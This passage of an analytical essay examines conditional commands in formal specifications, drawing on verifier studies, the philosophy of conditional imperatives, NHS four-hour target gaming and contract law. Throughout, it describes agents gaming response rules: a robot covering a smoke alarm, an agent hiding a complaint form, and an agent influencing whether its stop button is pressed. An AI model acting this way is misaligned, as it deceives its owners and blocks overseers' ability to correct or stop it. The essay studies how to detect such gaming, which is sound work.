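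Measured rates of impossible preconditions are very low. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five language models write contracts and proofs for 762 Verus functions, using four workflows. Of the 7,081 accepted programs analysed, Verus proved the precondition impossible in about 0.1%, or at most ten or so. In 1.4%, it proved that the postcondition ruled out nothing. Some of these empty contracts matched reference contracts with the same defect, so the models did not invent all of them.

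Preconditions that exclude too many inputs, much as a parcel robot might accept only small boxes, may be more common. In about 9% of the accepted programs, Verus tried and failed to prove that the model's precondition admitted every input the reference admitted. Wang and colleagues stress that a failed proof does not confirm a difference, since Verus may have missed a valid proof. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), another evaluation of generated specifications, states that its runs can't measure how common such preconditions are. The problem is at least easy to detect with examples. When Wang and colleagues deliberately tightened 394 preconditions, ordinary test cases with correct outputs exposed 391 of them.

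Missing postconditions are far more common than impossible preconditions. *Spec-Harness* (2026) found that 22.7% of 14,936 verified specifications for Java programs had no postcondition. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reproduced an existing system with a newer model and tested it on a standard set of short programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, and 94.7% of those had no postcondition. The example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either, so this wasn't gaming. In the parcel rule, leaving out the postcondition corresponds to replacing the delivery with "true", so that the robot may pick up parcels and do anything with them.

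The 0.1% figure is reassuring about how these models write contracts in ordinary use, but it doesn't predict what they would do after heavy training on the verifier's verdict, because Wang and colleagues measured existing models without training them to maximise acceptance. In the AlphaVerus test, by contrast, each success became an example for later attempts, and a single trick came to dominate them.

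A test similar to the strengthening test exists for machine-checked mathematics, where a theorem's hypotheses act as the precondition. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes replacing a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary new statement and rerunning the proof. If the proof still works, the hypotheses most likely contradict each other. A theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions that occur in optics, prompted the check. Its formal version had been judged faithful in a comparison with the original text, but its assumptions about the order and completeness of the list of zeros could not both be true, so the theorem applied to nothing even though its proof was valid.

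## Conditional commands and commands to make a conditional true

Philosophers disagree about what an order containing an "if" requires. On one view, it is an order to make a material conditional true, which is how a response formula treats the parcel rule. Dorothy Edgington argues against this view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals*. In her example, a doctor tells a nurse, "If the patient is still alive in the morning, change the dressing." The nurse then smothers the patient, which makes the material conditional true.

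### The nurse and the head of department

The trigger here is the patient's being alive in the morning, the response is a change of dressing, and the nurse has prevented the trigger. The argument against the material reading has six steps:

1. If the order is to make the material conditional true, the nurse must make it the case that at least one of two things happens: the patient is dead by morning, or the nurse changes the dressing.
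2. Anyone who brings about either alternative has carried out such an order.
3. The nurse brought about the first alternative.
4. On this reading, therefore, the nurse carried out the doctor's order.
5. But the nurse did not carry out the doctor's order.
6. So the doctor did not order the nurse to make the material conditional true.

A program that checked a log of the night against the matching response formula would agree with step 4, since the trigger never occurred.

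The phrase "make it the case" in step 1 affects who counts as having carried out the order. *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I* (Vranas, 2008) discusses Anthony Kenny's point that people told to *make* a conditional true have not done so if it comes true through no doing of their own. Under that wording, a nurse whose patient dies naturally in the night has not carried out the order, but the nurse who smothers the patient with a pillow has. An order to *let it be* the case that the conditional is true is carried out no matter who or what makes it true. That version is closer to a temporal logic formula, whose truth depends only on what happens in the run.

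A defender of the material reading can reject step 5 by arguing that the nurse did carry out the order, and that we hesitate to say so only because the method was so terrible. On this view, every order comes with unstated conventions about reasonable ways to obey it, and killing the patient is a totally unreasonable way. Edgington compares this case with a nurse who changes the dressing so incompetently that the patient almost strangles. That nurse has clearly obeyed the doctor, though not in the intended way, but Edgington thinks it is a stretch to say the same of the nurse who kills the patient.

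Since the horror of the killing may distort our judgment, Edgington adds a milder case. Fred asks his head of department to bring it about that he gives the Kant lectures if the university extends his appointment. She agrees, then does everything she can to prevent the extension. She may break no professional rule, but her efforts still don't seem to be a way of doing what Fred asked, even an unintended one.

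This argument relies on how we would describe the cases, and a determined defender could accept the odd descriptions. But the reply about conventions does little to help specification writers. Conventions limit what people do because both sides know them. A reinforcement learner that starts with random actions and a reward for satisfying a formula has no such conventions to limit it, so the designer has to write down every forbidden way of satisfying the formula.

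Another repair draws on the philosopher Frank Jackson's account of "if" statements. He holds that they have the truth conditions of the material conditional, but that a speaker also signals that they would stand by the statement if they learned the "if" part was true. In the ward example, the doctor orders the nurse to make the conditional true and indicates that she would give the same order if she knew the patient would live. Edgington replies that the nurse has still carried out an order and has no reason to care what the doctor would have commanded in a different situation.

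### The sealed envelope

On the rival reading, the order has force only if its condition holds. In *Imperative conditionals*, Parsons (2015) explains this with an image from Michael Dummett. An officer receives a sealed envelope marked "To be opened in the event that the weather is fine", and the message inside is "Attack at dawn". If the weather is fine, the officer must attack. If it isn't, the envelope stays shut and the officer has no order to carry out. By preventing the condition from holding, the nurse has kept the order from taking effect, which is different from obeying it.

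The automaton for the parcel rule also stays in "nothing owed" until a pickup, but it accepts both a run without a pickup and a run in which the robot delivered every parcel.

Peter Vranas gives the two kinds of run different values. In his example from *Imperatives, Logic of* (2010), the order "If it rains, run" is satisfied if it rains and you run, violated if it rains and you don't run, and avoided if it doesn't rain. "Avoided" here means only that the condition failed, whatever the cause, so it applies whether the patient dies naturally or the nurse kills them. Antecedent avoidance is narrower because the agent's own behaviour must have made the trigger rarer.

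| Outcome | Order to make the conditional true | Conditional order |
|---|---|---|
| Patient alive, dressing changed | carried out | satisfied |
| Patient alive, dressing not changed | not carried out | violated |
| Patient not alive | carried out | avoided |

To show that the third value is needed, Vranas compares two bets. One person bets that the material conditional "if he proposes, you will marry him" is true. Another bets that you will marry him, on the condition that he proposes. If he never proposes, the first person wins, while the second neither wins nor loses. Promises work like the second bet. Suppose you promise to marry him if he proposes. If he doesn't propose, you have neither kept nor broken your promise.

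Dummett objected that the comparison with bets fails when the person given the order controls the condition. Suppose someone tells you, "If you go out, wear your coat." You can't find your coat, so you stay in to comply. Dummett thought this satisfied the order, which he considered the same as "Don't go out without wearing your coat".

Vranas replies that you have complied only in the sense of not violating the order, and that this doesn't mean you have satisfied it. He also denies that the two orders are the same. If you stay in but happen to wear your coat, you have satisfied "Don't go out without wearing your coat", but it seems wrong to say that you have satisfied "If you go out, wear your coat".

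Part of this dispute is about words. *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II* (Vranas, 2011) considers the order "If you meet her, warn her" and someone who avoids meeting her because they don't want to warn her. Vranas defines "obeyed" as "not violated", without claiming that this matches everyday usage, so this person obeys the order but doesn't satisfy it. Dummett could accept that description. He held that the difference between satisfying and avoiding an order has no significance, because both have the same consequences: no liability to punishment and no right to a reward.

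For a reinforcement learner, the treatment of a conditional command depends on what the designer rewards. Rewarding the probability of satisfaction follows Dummett, while rewarding deliveries and penalizing lost parcels follows Vranas, with a separate number for each of the three values. The two schemes can train very different robots, so the distinction matters in practice.

### Which part should adapt to the other

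Vranas gives another reason to keep the third value. An order to close the window at noon if it is raining then seems different from an order that there be no rain at noon if you leave the window open. The first is about the window, while the second seems to require control of the weather. But as orders to make a material conditional true, they are identical, since both exclude only rain with an open window.

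Parsons bases an argument on this difference. The order "Attack at dawn if the weather is fine" directs the officer to fit the attack to the weather, not to change the weather. An order to make the material conditional true rules out only fine weather without an attack, so the officer could obey it by attacking or by spoiling the weather.

Parsons argues that replacing the material conditional with a more sophisticated one wouldn't help. Whatever conditional we choose, there must be some situations in which the officer complies without attacking, or the order would just be "Attack at dawn". Those situations presumably have something in common, so the officer can read the order as "attack, or bring about whatever those situations have in common". Similarly, if a designer gives each run a pass or a fail, and some runs pass without a response, then an agent that can produce those runs can pass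 without responding. A different logic could change which runs those are, but it couldn't remove the option unless every passing run had to contain a response.

A second objection is that the direction comes from our knowledge of the world and not from the word "if". We take the attack to be the part that should adapt because officers control attacks and nobody controls the weather. Parsons answers that the direction seems to remain even if we imagine an officer with a weather machine. Since intuitions about science fiction may be unreliable, he also offers a more ordinary pair of orders:

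- "Run if you see the tiger!"
- "See the tiger only if you run!"

On the material reading, both orders exclude only seeing the tiger without running. Yet the first seems to tell you to fit your running to what you see, while the second tells you to fit what you see to whether you run. You have some control over seeing as well as running, since you can look away or stay out of the tiger's part of the forest. Parsons concludes that a difference in control can't explain this difference in direction.

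The example is less decisive than it looks, because we have much more control over whether we run than over whether we see a tiger, and the second order is so strange that it's hard to trust any intuition about it. Parsons writes that he is not "entirely sure" what to think about these cases, and claims only that the other side needs to answer the argument.

The parcel rule can express two natural orders, and the robot largely controls both pickup and delivery. "If you pick up a parcel, deliver it" and "Pick up a parcel only if you will deliver it" both translate to G(pickup → F deliver), so a reader can't tell from the formula alone which one the designer meant. Suppose the robot leaves an awkward parcel on the shelf because it would probably lose it. Under the second order, it is doing what its owner asked. Under the first, the owner expects it to do something about deliveries, and leaving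 the parcel seems to miss the point.

### Plans for a condition that never comes true

We could also judge the nurse by what would have happened if the patient had lived. Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals suggests this approach, because it counts "if A, then B" as true when B is true in the nearest possible situation in which A is true, meaning the one that differs least from the actual situation. An order to make such a conditional true would not be satisfied just because A is false.

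Edgington argues that this reading is too strict. Suppose I tell you, "If it rains, take your umbrella." You forget the umbrella, and it doesn't rain. In the nearest situation where it does rain, you also leave it at home, so on this reading you have disobeyed me. Edgington thinks this is plainly wrong, because conditional orders make no demands on what people do in other possible worlds. In a similar case from Parsons, an officer ordered to attack if the weather is fine sees that rain is certain and takes a powerful sleeping pill. It rains. The officer would have slept through the attack even if the weather had been fine, but intuitively hasn't disobeyed.

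In *Compliance and Command III*, Fine offers a different way to take the unrealised cases into account. Fine imagines giving a robot information and instructions from which it must work out what to do. On this account, a conditional instruction is complied with by a plan, which assigns an action to every situation. A plan that complies with "If it rains, take an umbrella" assigns the action of taking an umbrella to situations in which it rains. The instruction requires nothing in situations where the condition fails.

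Fine reaches plans through a puzzle about instructions that offer a choice:

- Either take an umbrella if it rains and a parasol if it's sunny, or wear a coat if it rains and a hat if it's sunny.
- Either take an umbrella if it rains and wear a hat if it's sunny, or wear a coat if it rains and take a parasol if it's sunny.

In rain, both instructions allow an umbrella or a coat, and in sunshine both allow a parasol or a hat, so an observer can't tell from what someone does on any one day which instruction they are following. The observer has to look at the whole plan, because someone preparing for the first instruction might pack an umbrella and a parasol, while someone preparing for the second might pack an umbrella and a hat.

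A policy is close to a plan in this sense. Suppose two robots never pick up a parcel, but if someone placed one in their grippers, the first would deliver it and the second would drop it. Their runs are identical, so they have the same satisfaction probability, but only the first has a plan that complies with the parcel rule. Forcing the trigger in a test, as Bacchiani recommends, would reveal the difference.

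Fine suggests that we can understand an instruction as calling first for readiness to act, and only then for outward action. On that understanding, the officer who takes the sleeping pill fails to comply, contrary to Parsons's verdict, because the officer is no longer ready to attack. Fine says that we don't have to understand instructions this way. Which understanding is better may depend on the job. For example, a fire warden who takes a sleeping pill on a damp night has arguably let the building's owner down even if there is no fire.

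Considering the nurse's plans still doesn't show that the nurse disobeyed the doctor. A nurse could lay out a clean dressing, fully intend to use it if the patient survives, and then smother the patient at midnight. The part of the plan for a living patient in the morning complies with the doctor's order, and the order doesn't cover the part about what the nurse does at midnight.

Fine also distinguishes an objective understanding of the condition, on which it holds or fails whether or not the agent knows, from a subjective one, on which it concerns what the agent is aware of. Fine notes that the two coincide if agents always know the circumstances that bear on what they should do. A robot that covers its own smoke alarm may not know about a fire. If the building then burns and the robot evacuates nobody, it has violated "If there is a fire, evacuate the building" on the objective understanding,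 but on the subjective one it has avoided the order.

### Avoided orders in a specification

The doctor's order concerns one morning, but a response formula applies at every step of a run. To extend the three values to a whole run, we need a rule for combining orders with "and". Vranas proposes that a combined order is avoided if all its parts are avoided, violated if at least one part is violated, and satisfied otherwise. We can treat the parcel rule as one conditional order for each step, joined by "and". The rule is then avoided in a run without a pickup, violated in a run where at least one pickup is never followed by a delivery, and satisfied in a run with at least one pickup and a delivery after every pickup.

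The choice of rule matters. In 1936, Bruno de Finetti, a founder of modern probability theory, proposed that a conditional statement can be true, false or undefined, and that it is undefined when its "if" part is false. In his system, an "and" statement is true only if both parts are true. To illustrate a problem with this, Edgington describes a mother who promises her children the beach if it doesn't rain tomorrow and the cinema if it does. One condition must be false, so one part of the promise is undefined and the whole can never be true, although the children can rightly rely on it. With de Finetti's "and", a robot would satisfy the parcel rule only if it picked up a parcel at every step.

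A designer can adopt Vranas's three-valued reading without new software, because the parcel formula identifies the violated runs and the strengthening test separates the avoided runs from the satisfied ones. Excluding the avoided runs from the count gives the probability of a response conditional on a trigger, which has the problems described earlier.

The third value can also reveal conflicts between rules. Vranas notes that you can comply with both "If you sing, dance" and "If you sing, don't dance" by not singing. Suppose one manager tells a warehouse robot, "If you pick up a parcel, take it to the loading dock," and another tells it, "If you pick up a parcel, don't take it to the loading dock." The robot can follow both rules by never picking up a parcel. Two perfect satisfaction scores would hide the conflict, but a record that marks every run as avoided would give the managers a reason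 to look for one.

On the three-valued reading, avoidance no longer counts as success, but it doesn't count as failure either. In the nurse's case, if the patient had died naturally, the order would still have been avoided, and the nurse would be blameless. If the doctor had given no order, the killing would be just as wrong. The nurse's guilt therefore depends on the separate prohibition on killing patients, not on the status of the order.

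In *Making Conditional Speech Acts in the Material Way*, Silva defends the material conditional and disagrees with Edgington about the meaning of "if", but agrees that the nurse has not carried out the doctor's command. Silva rejects step 1 of the argument because it places the whole conditional inside the order. In Silva's version the order is inside the conditional: either the patient will not be alive in the morning, or the nurse must change the dressing. The nurse could carry out this command only by changing the dressing, and could disobey it only by leaving a living patient's dressing unchanged. By killing the patient the nurse did neither, but broke a tacit presumption that nurses preserve their patients' lives.

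The head of department is harder to judge. No general rule forbids her to oppose an extension, and she might have good reasons, such as a shortage of money. She is presumably working against Fred's wish to keep his job, which he didn't mention when he asked for the lectures.

A designer who objects to an idle robot needs a separate requirement. One candidate is G(parcel waiting → F pickup), but this is another conditional order, and a robot that can block the conveyor belt can avoid it too. An unconditional requirement, such as "never block the conveyor belt" or the prohibition on killing patients, can't be avoided this way. In Vranas's system, it can only be satisfied or violated, because it has no condition that could fail.

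### Wanting something on a condition

Conditional orders often express conditional desires, and Edgington's account of these desires explains why we can't tell from the order alone whether avoidance is welcome. To want B if A is to prefer A with B to A without B. In her example, I have entered a competition that I have a very small chance of winning, and I want you to tell Fred straight away if I win. That means I prefer winning with your telling Fred to winning without your telling him.

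When I say "If I win, tell Fred", it doesn't mean that I want the material conditional "I win → you tell Fred" to be true. Suppose that my chance of winning is 1 in 1,000, and that if I win, there is an even chance that you will tell Fred. Winning is worth 100 to me if you tell him and 90 if you don't, and losing is worth 0. The conditional is false only if I win and you don't tell Fred, so learning that it is false would be wonderful news, worth 90. If I learned only that it was true, my prospects would be worth about 0.05, because I would almost certainly have lost. A friend could guarantee that the conditional is true by withdrawing my entry. I would be furious because I wanted to win, not because of anything I had said about Fred.

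Reasons can also be conditional. Vranas considers the order "If the volcano erupts, flee" and the fact that, if it erupts, fleeing is better for your health than staying. This fact compares two outcomes in which the volcano erupts, so it gives you no reason to want an eruption or to want to avoid one.

The doctor's order is likewise a comparison between two mornings on which the patient is alive. The nurse knew from the purpose of a hospital that the doctor also wanted the patient to live. "If there is a fire, evacuate the building" has the same form. It is a comparison between two fires, one with an evacuation and one without. The building's owner would prefer no fire at all, but this wish, like the doctor's, is not part of the order.

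## Telling intended prevention from gaming

The owner of an office building would rather have no fires, while the owner of a warehouse wants pickups. The rules for responding to fires and to pickups have the same form, so it helps to sort triggers by what the designer wants to happen to them.

| Kind of trigger | What the designer wants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard trigger | The agent prevents it | A fire; a low battery |
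| Service trigger | It happens and the agent responds | A parcel to collect; a customer's order |
| Signal trigger | The agent leaves its occurrence alone | A complaint; an operator's press of a stop button |

A signal trigger lets somebody other than the agent report a problem or make a decision, which works only if the agent doesn't interfere. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) shows that rewarding an agent for obeying a stop button gives the agent an incentive to influence whether anyone presses it. The agent can end up preventing the press if the reward is low, or provoking it if the reward is high.

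An agent can leave a signal alone and still make it less frequent by preventing the problem that triggers it. A shop manager who wants customers to feel free to complain is still glad to get fewer complaints because fewer orders go wrong. The manager wants the agent to prevent bad orders without changing how likely customers are to complain when an order does go wrong.

The kind also depends on the designer and the occasion. Fire is a hazard trigger in an office but a service trigger at a fire brigade's training ground, where the instructors light fires so that trainees can put them out. A parcel is normally a service trigger, but not if it is leaking acid. Since a formula records none of this, one needs some other way to decide whether an agent that prevented a trigger did what its designer wanted. Four tests seem natural:

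1. **Signing test:** would the designer sign the stronger formula G ¬trigger, "the trigger never occurs"?
2. **Detection test:** did the agent remove the underlying condition, or only its detection?
3. **Cost test:** did prevention cost something else the designer values?
4. **Response test:** would the agent have responded well if the trigger had occurred?

### Would the designer sign "never"?

The strengthening test checks whether a run satisfies G ¬trigger, meaning that the trigger never occurs. In the signing test, the designer decides whether to sign the same formula as a requirement. The office owner would sign "there is never a fire", but the warehouse owner would refuse to sign "the robot never picks up a parcel". The designer can answer this one question for each rule before training starts, and the answer is enough to identify the idle parcel robot as a problem.

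But an owner who signs approves an outcome, not every means of achieving it. A robot could prevent fires by locking everybody out of the office and cutting off the electricity. The wording matters too. An owner who signs "the smoke alarm never sounds" is probably thinking of a building without fires, but that wording also allows the robot to cover the alarm.

A refusal can also mislead. The warehouse owner who won't sign "never pick up a parcel" would still be pleased if the robot left the leaking one on the shelf. The owner might refuse to sign "the battery is never low", because the robot would then have to turn back from every long delivery, but still want low batteries to be rare and the robot to charge when there is no work.

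A softer test is whether the designer would be glad if the trigger became rarer and everything else stayed the same. This works for the battery case, but prevention rarely leaves everything else the same. Both tests also require the designer to know which events set off the label, to be able to compare "never triggered" with "triggered and answered", and to give the same answer for every occurrence.

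### Condition and detection

Unlike the signing test, the detection test distinguishes the robot that clears away oily rags from the one that covers the smoke alarm. It requires measuring the event in a way the agent can't affect. It is especially useful for signal triggers, because an agent can often suppress a report much more easily than it can fix the problem.

The idle parcel robot passes this test because it deceives no sensor and the pickups really don't happen. The nurse who smothers the patient also passes, because the patient is in fact dead in the morning. Removing the underlying condition therefore doesn't prove good behaviour when the designer wanted that condition to hold.

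An agent can also fail the test while doing what its designer would like. Suppose the office's smoke alarm hangs above a toaster and sounds every week because of burnt toast. A robot moves the alarm across the kitchen, where it detects real fires equally well. The owner is grateful, even though the robot has changed only the detection.

To apply the test, we have to know what the trigger stands for, and it could stand for several things. A "low battery" label might mean that the gauge reads below 20%, that the battery holds little charge, or that the robot can't get back to the charger. Moving the charger closer to the robot's route removes only the last of these. Whether that counts as fixing the problem depends on why the designer cared about the battery.

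### The price of prevention

Standing still stops the warehouse's deliveries, and smothering the patient ends a life. The cost test therefore correctly classifies both as gaming, although both pass the detection test. It also classifies as gaming the case of the robot that prevents fires by locking everyone out.

Taken literally, though, it rules out nearly all prevention, because even welcome prevention takes time or money. The question must be whether the prevention costs more than it is worth. Suppose a fire would cost the office owner £500,000, and clearing away rags cuts the yearly chance of a fire from 10% to 1%. The work is worth 0.09 × £500,000 = £45,000 a year. If the robot spends an hour a week on it and its time is worth £30 an hour, the work costs £1,560 a year. Closing the office every summer might reduce the risk just as much but cost £200,000 in lost business, and the owner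 would object.

Some gaming causes no visible harm. If the chance of a fire is 10% a year, then in nine years out of ten there is no fire, and the robot that covered the alarm causes the owner no loss. It still exposes the owner to extra risk, so an auditor must estimate possible losses in addition to counting actual ones.

Even an exact comparison may show no difference if it leaves out something the designer values. The task reward of Bacchiani's taxis, for example, covers the passenger's trip but not the taxi's upkeep.

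The cost test thus requires a list of everything the designer values and roughly how much each item matters. A designer who had such a list could have put it in the reward. The test is still practical because people often notice when something they value is lost, even if they would never have thought to list it.

### Readiness to respond

An owner whose building never catches fire still wants the evacuation robot to work. The response test checks whether an agent can respond when the trigger occurs. Engineers can often run it by forcing the trigger, for example by starting the taxi with its maintenance warning on. The test exposes agents that avoid a trigger because they can't handle it.

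Many gaming agents would pass. An idle robot might deliver perfectly if somebody put a parcel in its gripper. A robot that guards its stop button might stop at once if the operator got past it and pressed the button. But a robot that clears away rags and has a broken loudspeaker would fail, even though it really does prevent fires and its owner wants it to. The owner should repair the loudspeaker and let the robot keep clearing rags.

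The test also depends on which hypothetical trigger we choose. If a robot accepts only small boxes, an engineer who tests it with a small box learns nothing about the awkward parcels it refuses. The forced triggers should resemble the ones the agent prevented, but the engineer has the least data about those. We must also know what a good response is. This is fairly clear for an evacuation but less clear for a complaint, where a good response might be a refund, a repair or an honest explanation.

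### "Answer every complaint"

Suppose an agent manages a shop's orders, customer messages and website. The agent has one rule, G(complaint → F answer). In a typical month, 100 orders go wrong, and 40 of the customers affected want to complain. All 40 find the complaint form and send it in.

The agent can reduce complaints in three ways. It can check orders before they leave, so that only 10 go wrong. It can warn customers that a complaint takes months and may cost them their discount, so that only 4 of the 100 affected customers still want to complain. Or it can hide the complaint form behind so many menus that only 4 of the 40 customers who want to complain find it.

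| Per month | No change | Better service | Discouragement | Hidden form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders that go wrong | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Customers who want to complain | 40 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Complaints that arrive | 40 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bad orders that go unreported | 60 | 6 | 96 | 96 |

The formula depends only on the third row and on whether the agent answers those complaints. If each answer independently succeeds with probability 0.95 and each complaint has its own propositions, the chance of satisfying the rule for a whole month is 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13 with no change and 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 under each of the three strategies. The three strategies can also produce identical logs of complaints and answers. If the agent is penalized for effort, it will prefer the strategy that takes the least, and hiding a form takes much less effort than checking every order.

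The signing test doesn't help here. A manager who thinks of contented customers might sign "there are never any complaints", thereby approving all three strategies. One who sees complaints as useful information would refuse, but that would reject better service along with the other two.

The response test doesn't distinguish the strategies either. Under each one, the agent answers the complaints that arrive, and it might answer a forced complaint just as well. A tester who submits a complaint directly to the agent, without looking for the form, would find nothing wrong.

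The detection test does better. Checking orders removes the bad orders, while hiding the form only stops customers from reporting them. Discouragement is harder to classify because it leaves the bad order in place but removed the customer's wish to complain in 36 of 40 cases. The manager has to decide which of these is the underlying condition that complaints were supposed to reveal. A manager who wants to find and fix mistakes would choose the bad order.

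The cost test needs the same decision. Better service is the only strategy with an obvious drawback, the time spent checking orders. With discouragement or the hidden form, the manager doesn't learn about 36 more bad orders a month and probably loses some customers, but neither loss appears in the complaints log. To measure these losses, the manager could inspect a random sample of orders and survey customers who didn't complain. Counting visits to the help pages would also expose the hidden form, since 36 people looked for it without finding it.

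Complaints can fall because service has improved. The National Audit Office's *Improving Emergency Care in England* (2004) describes St Thomas' Hospital in London, where the share of emergency patients who spent less than four hours in the department rose from under 60% to over 90% between 2002 and 2004, while complaints fell by half. Better service is the obvious explanation, and patient surveys at departments with shorter waits support it. The waiting times alone would be weaker evidence, because hospitals were under heavy pressure to report short ones.

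### Ambulances outside emergency departments

That pressure came from a target in the form of a response formula. In 2000, the British government announced that by the end of 2004 no patient in England should spend more than four hours in an accident and emergency (A&E) department. The trigger is the patient's arrival, and the response is admission to a ward, transfer or discharge within four hours. The government later lowered the requirement to 98% of patients and then to 95%.

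Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe a regime that published hospitals' ratings and put managers at greater risk of dismissal if they missed targets. The reported share of patients who spent over four hours in A&E fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004.

Bevan and Hood also list five ways hospitals gamed their A&E targets. In one, hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Their source is a 2003 report by the Commission for Health Improvement, an inspection body. They add that the queues may have delayed ambulances' responses to other seriously ill people, and cite a newspaper report of a death.

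Later accounts agree that the motive was to meet the four-hour target. A union official told the *Oxford Times* that A&E staff wouldn't move new patients onto hospital trolleys because the four-hour deadline would then apply. An *Observer* investigation, quoted in Reason's *Advances in Medical Technology*, found that some patients waited up to five hours in ambulances because departments wouldn't accept them until staff could guarantee treatment in time. The BBC's *Does the four-hour A&E target matter?* names ambulance queues as one of the two most common ways to game the system.

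Under the official rules, the practice should have gained hospitals very little. In a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 2002), the health minister David Lammy stated that a patient still in an ambulance after 15 minutes counts as having arrived. Under the same rule in NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions Monthly Return Definitions* (2019), the clock starts at handover or 15 minutes after the ambulance arrives, whichever is earlier.

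Suppose a patient arrives by ambulance at 10:00, enters the department at 11:30 and leaves for a ward at 15:00. If the clock starts at handover, the recorded time is three and a half hours, which meets the target. Under the official rule, the clock starts at 10:15 and the time is four and three-quarter hours, which doesn't. A hospital that recorded the shorter time would have missed the target and misreported the result. Only delaying handover by up to 15 minutes was gaming in the strict sense of obeying the letter of the target while defeating its purpose.

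Nobody knows how common the practice was. Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit of the reported figures. They estimate that between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed in the studies they cite, but these figures cover waiting lists and ambulance response times, not ambulance queues. The government asked ambulance services to count handovers delayed by 15 minutes or more, but Lammy told Parliament that the data were unvalidated, incomplete and of poor quality, and declined to publish them (Hansard, 2003).

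Press counts from later years give a rough idea of the queues. Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Claims of "patient stacking" in UK ambulances* reports the *Observer*'s figure of at least 44,000 delays in 15 months. A blog, Healthcare Economist, cites a newspaper's figure of 43,576 waits of over an hour and an official total of 4.3 million emergency journeys a year. Those waits are about 1% of journeys if the count covers one year, or 0.8% if it covers 15 months. Neither figure separates patients who waited because of the target from those who waited because the hospital had no room.

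Patients' own reports are also inconclusive. Official figures for 2004–05 show that 96% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported being seen in that time. Time in an ambulance could account for part of the gap, but the National Audit Office also notes that people who wait with nothing to do tend to overestimate how long they waited.

Other evidence suggests that much of the improvement was real. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined all 155 hospital trusts and found that waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the harmful side effects critics had predicted. Deaths are harder to hide than waits, which staff can leave unrecorded. Using data from 2011 to 2013, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimate that the target shortened affected patients'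 waits by 19 minutes and cut their deaths within 30 days by 14%. The target also led doctors to admit more patients to wards, some of them apparently just to end the recorded wait. A target can therefore do a lot of good even when some people game it.

### The four tests on the ambulance queues

The health department would have refused to sign "nobody ever arrives at A&E" for people with broken legs. It might have signed for some other patients, since the health service tries to treat people elsewhere when it can. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that NHS England made reducing or diverting demand a priority between 2023 and 2025. Whether the department would have signed therefore depends on the patient. When a patient was already in an ambulance at the door, the department clearly wanted the hospital to take them in and start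 treatment.

The detection test gives the strongest evidence of gaming. Holding patients outside left them just as ill and just as close to the hospital, and changed only when the clock started. But this applies only where staff recorded a late start. If they started the clock after 15 minutes, as the rule required, the hospital gained nothing more by holding patients longer, and some other explanation is more likely.

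Crowding is the obvious alternative explanation for ambulance queues. AACE, which represents ambulance services' chief executives, reports that about 20% of handovers took longer than 15 minutes in 2011 and 53% did in 2017–18. Hospitals last met the four-hour A&E target nationally in 2013–14. If they had been holding ambulances outside mainly to meet the target, one might expect the queues to have shrunk when this stopped working. The argument isn't conclusive, because managers told Gruber and colleagues that hospitals try to get as many patients as possible through in four hours, whether or not they reach the required percentage. Even so, *Delayed Hospital Handovers, and Clinical Assessment of Patients Waiting in Ambulances* (Higginson, France and Boyle, 2025) reports that hospitals still often hold ambulances outside. In 2025–26, only 74.9% of patients got through A&E in four hours.

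The practice does badly on the cost test because a waiting ambulance and its crew can't answer another emergency call. The harm to the patient inside is less certain, because if the department is full, the patient might otherwise wait in a corridor. The National Audit Office counted an average of 2,241 A&E patients in corridors during any 24-hour period in May 2026. The lost ambulance time is equally harmful whether the hospital is gaming the target or has run out of space, so we can't tell from the harm alone why the queue formed.

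The result of the response test depends on when we start the clock. Hospitals that held patients outside until they were confident of meeting the deadline would do very well if the clock started when they let those patients in. If it had started when the ambulance arrived, they would have missed the deadline for many of those patients, which was why they held them. As with the awkward parcels, a fair test has to use the triggers that the agent avoided.

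To tell whether a particular hospital gamed the target, an auditor would need to know, for each ambulance patient, when the ambulance arrived, when the clock started, and whether the department had a free space at the time. A clock that started late would show misreporting. If ambulances regularly waited outside while the department had the space and staff to treat their patients, crowding would not easily explain the wait.

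## Responsibility for preventing or cancelling an obligation

A hospital that has a free bed but keeps an ambulance waiting is responsible for the late start of its four-hour duty, whereas a hospital with no room is not. This suggests that avoidance is wrong when the agent is responsible for the duty not arising. Courts have long applied a version of this principle to contracts, and researchers have recently built one into learning agents.

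### The prevention doctrine

Many contracts contain a promise that depends on a condition, such as a promise to pay a broker if a sale goes through. Under the prevention doctrine, a party that wrongfully prevents a condition of its own duty can't use the condition's absence to avoid that duty. A standard statement of the doctrine is section 245 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. The section, as quoted in the California Court of Appeal's *Jacobs v. Tenneco West, Inc* (1986), applies when a party's breach "contributes materially to the non-occurrence of a condition" of one of its duties. The law then excuses the non-occurrence, so the party must perform the duty even though the condition was never met.

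In *Cantrell-Waind & Associates v. Guillaume Motorsports, Inc.* (1998), the Arkansas Court of Appeals considered a promise with the same form as the parcel rule. In August 1994, Guillaume Motorsports leased a property to a couple, the Bowers, with an option to buy it for $295,000. The company promised its broker $15,200 if the sale closed within two years. The trigger is a closing before the deadline, and the response is the payment.

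In April 1996 the Bowers decided to buy. Todd Williams, the company's president and only shareholder, offered them half of the broker's commission if they would delay the closing until after 1 August. They declined. Their bank approved the loan on 19 July. Williams had reportedly told the people arranging the sale that he would be abroad until August, but he never left the country. The Bowers' lawyer testified that Williams also refused to let anyone sign for him. The sale closed on 14 August, and the company didn't pay the broker.

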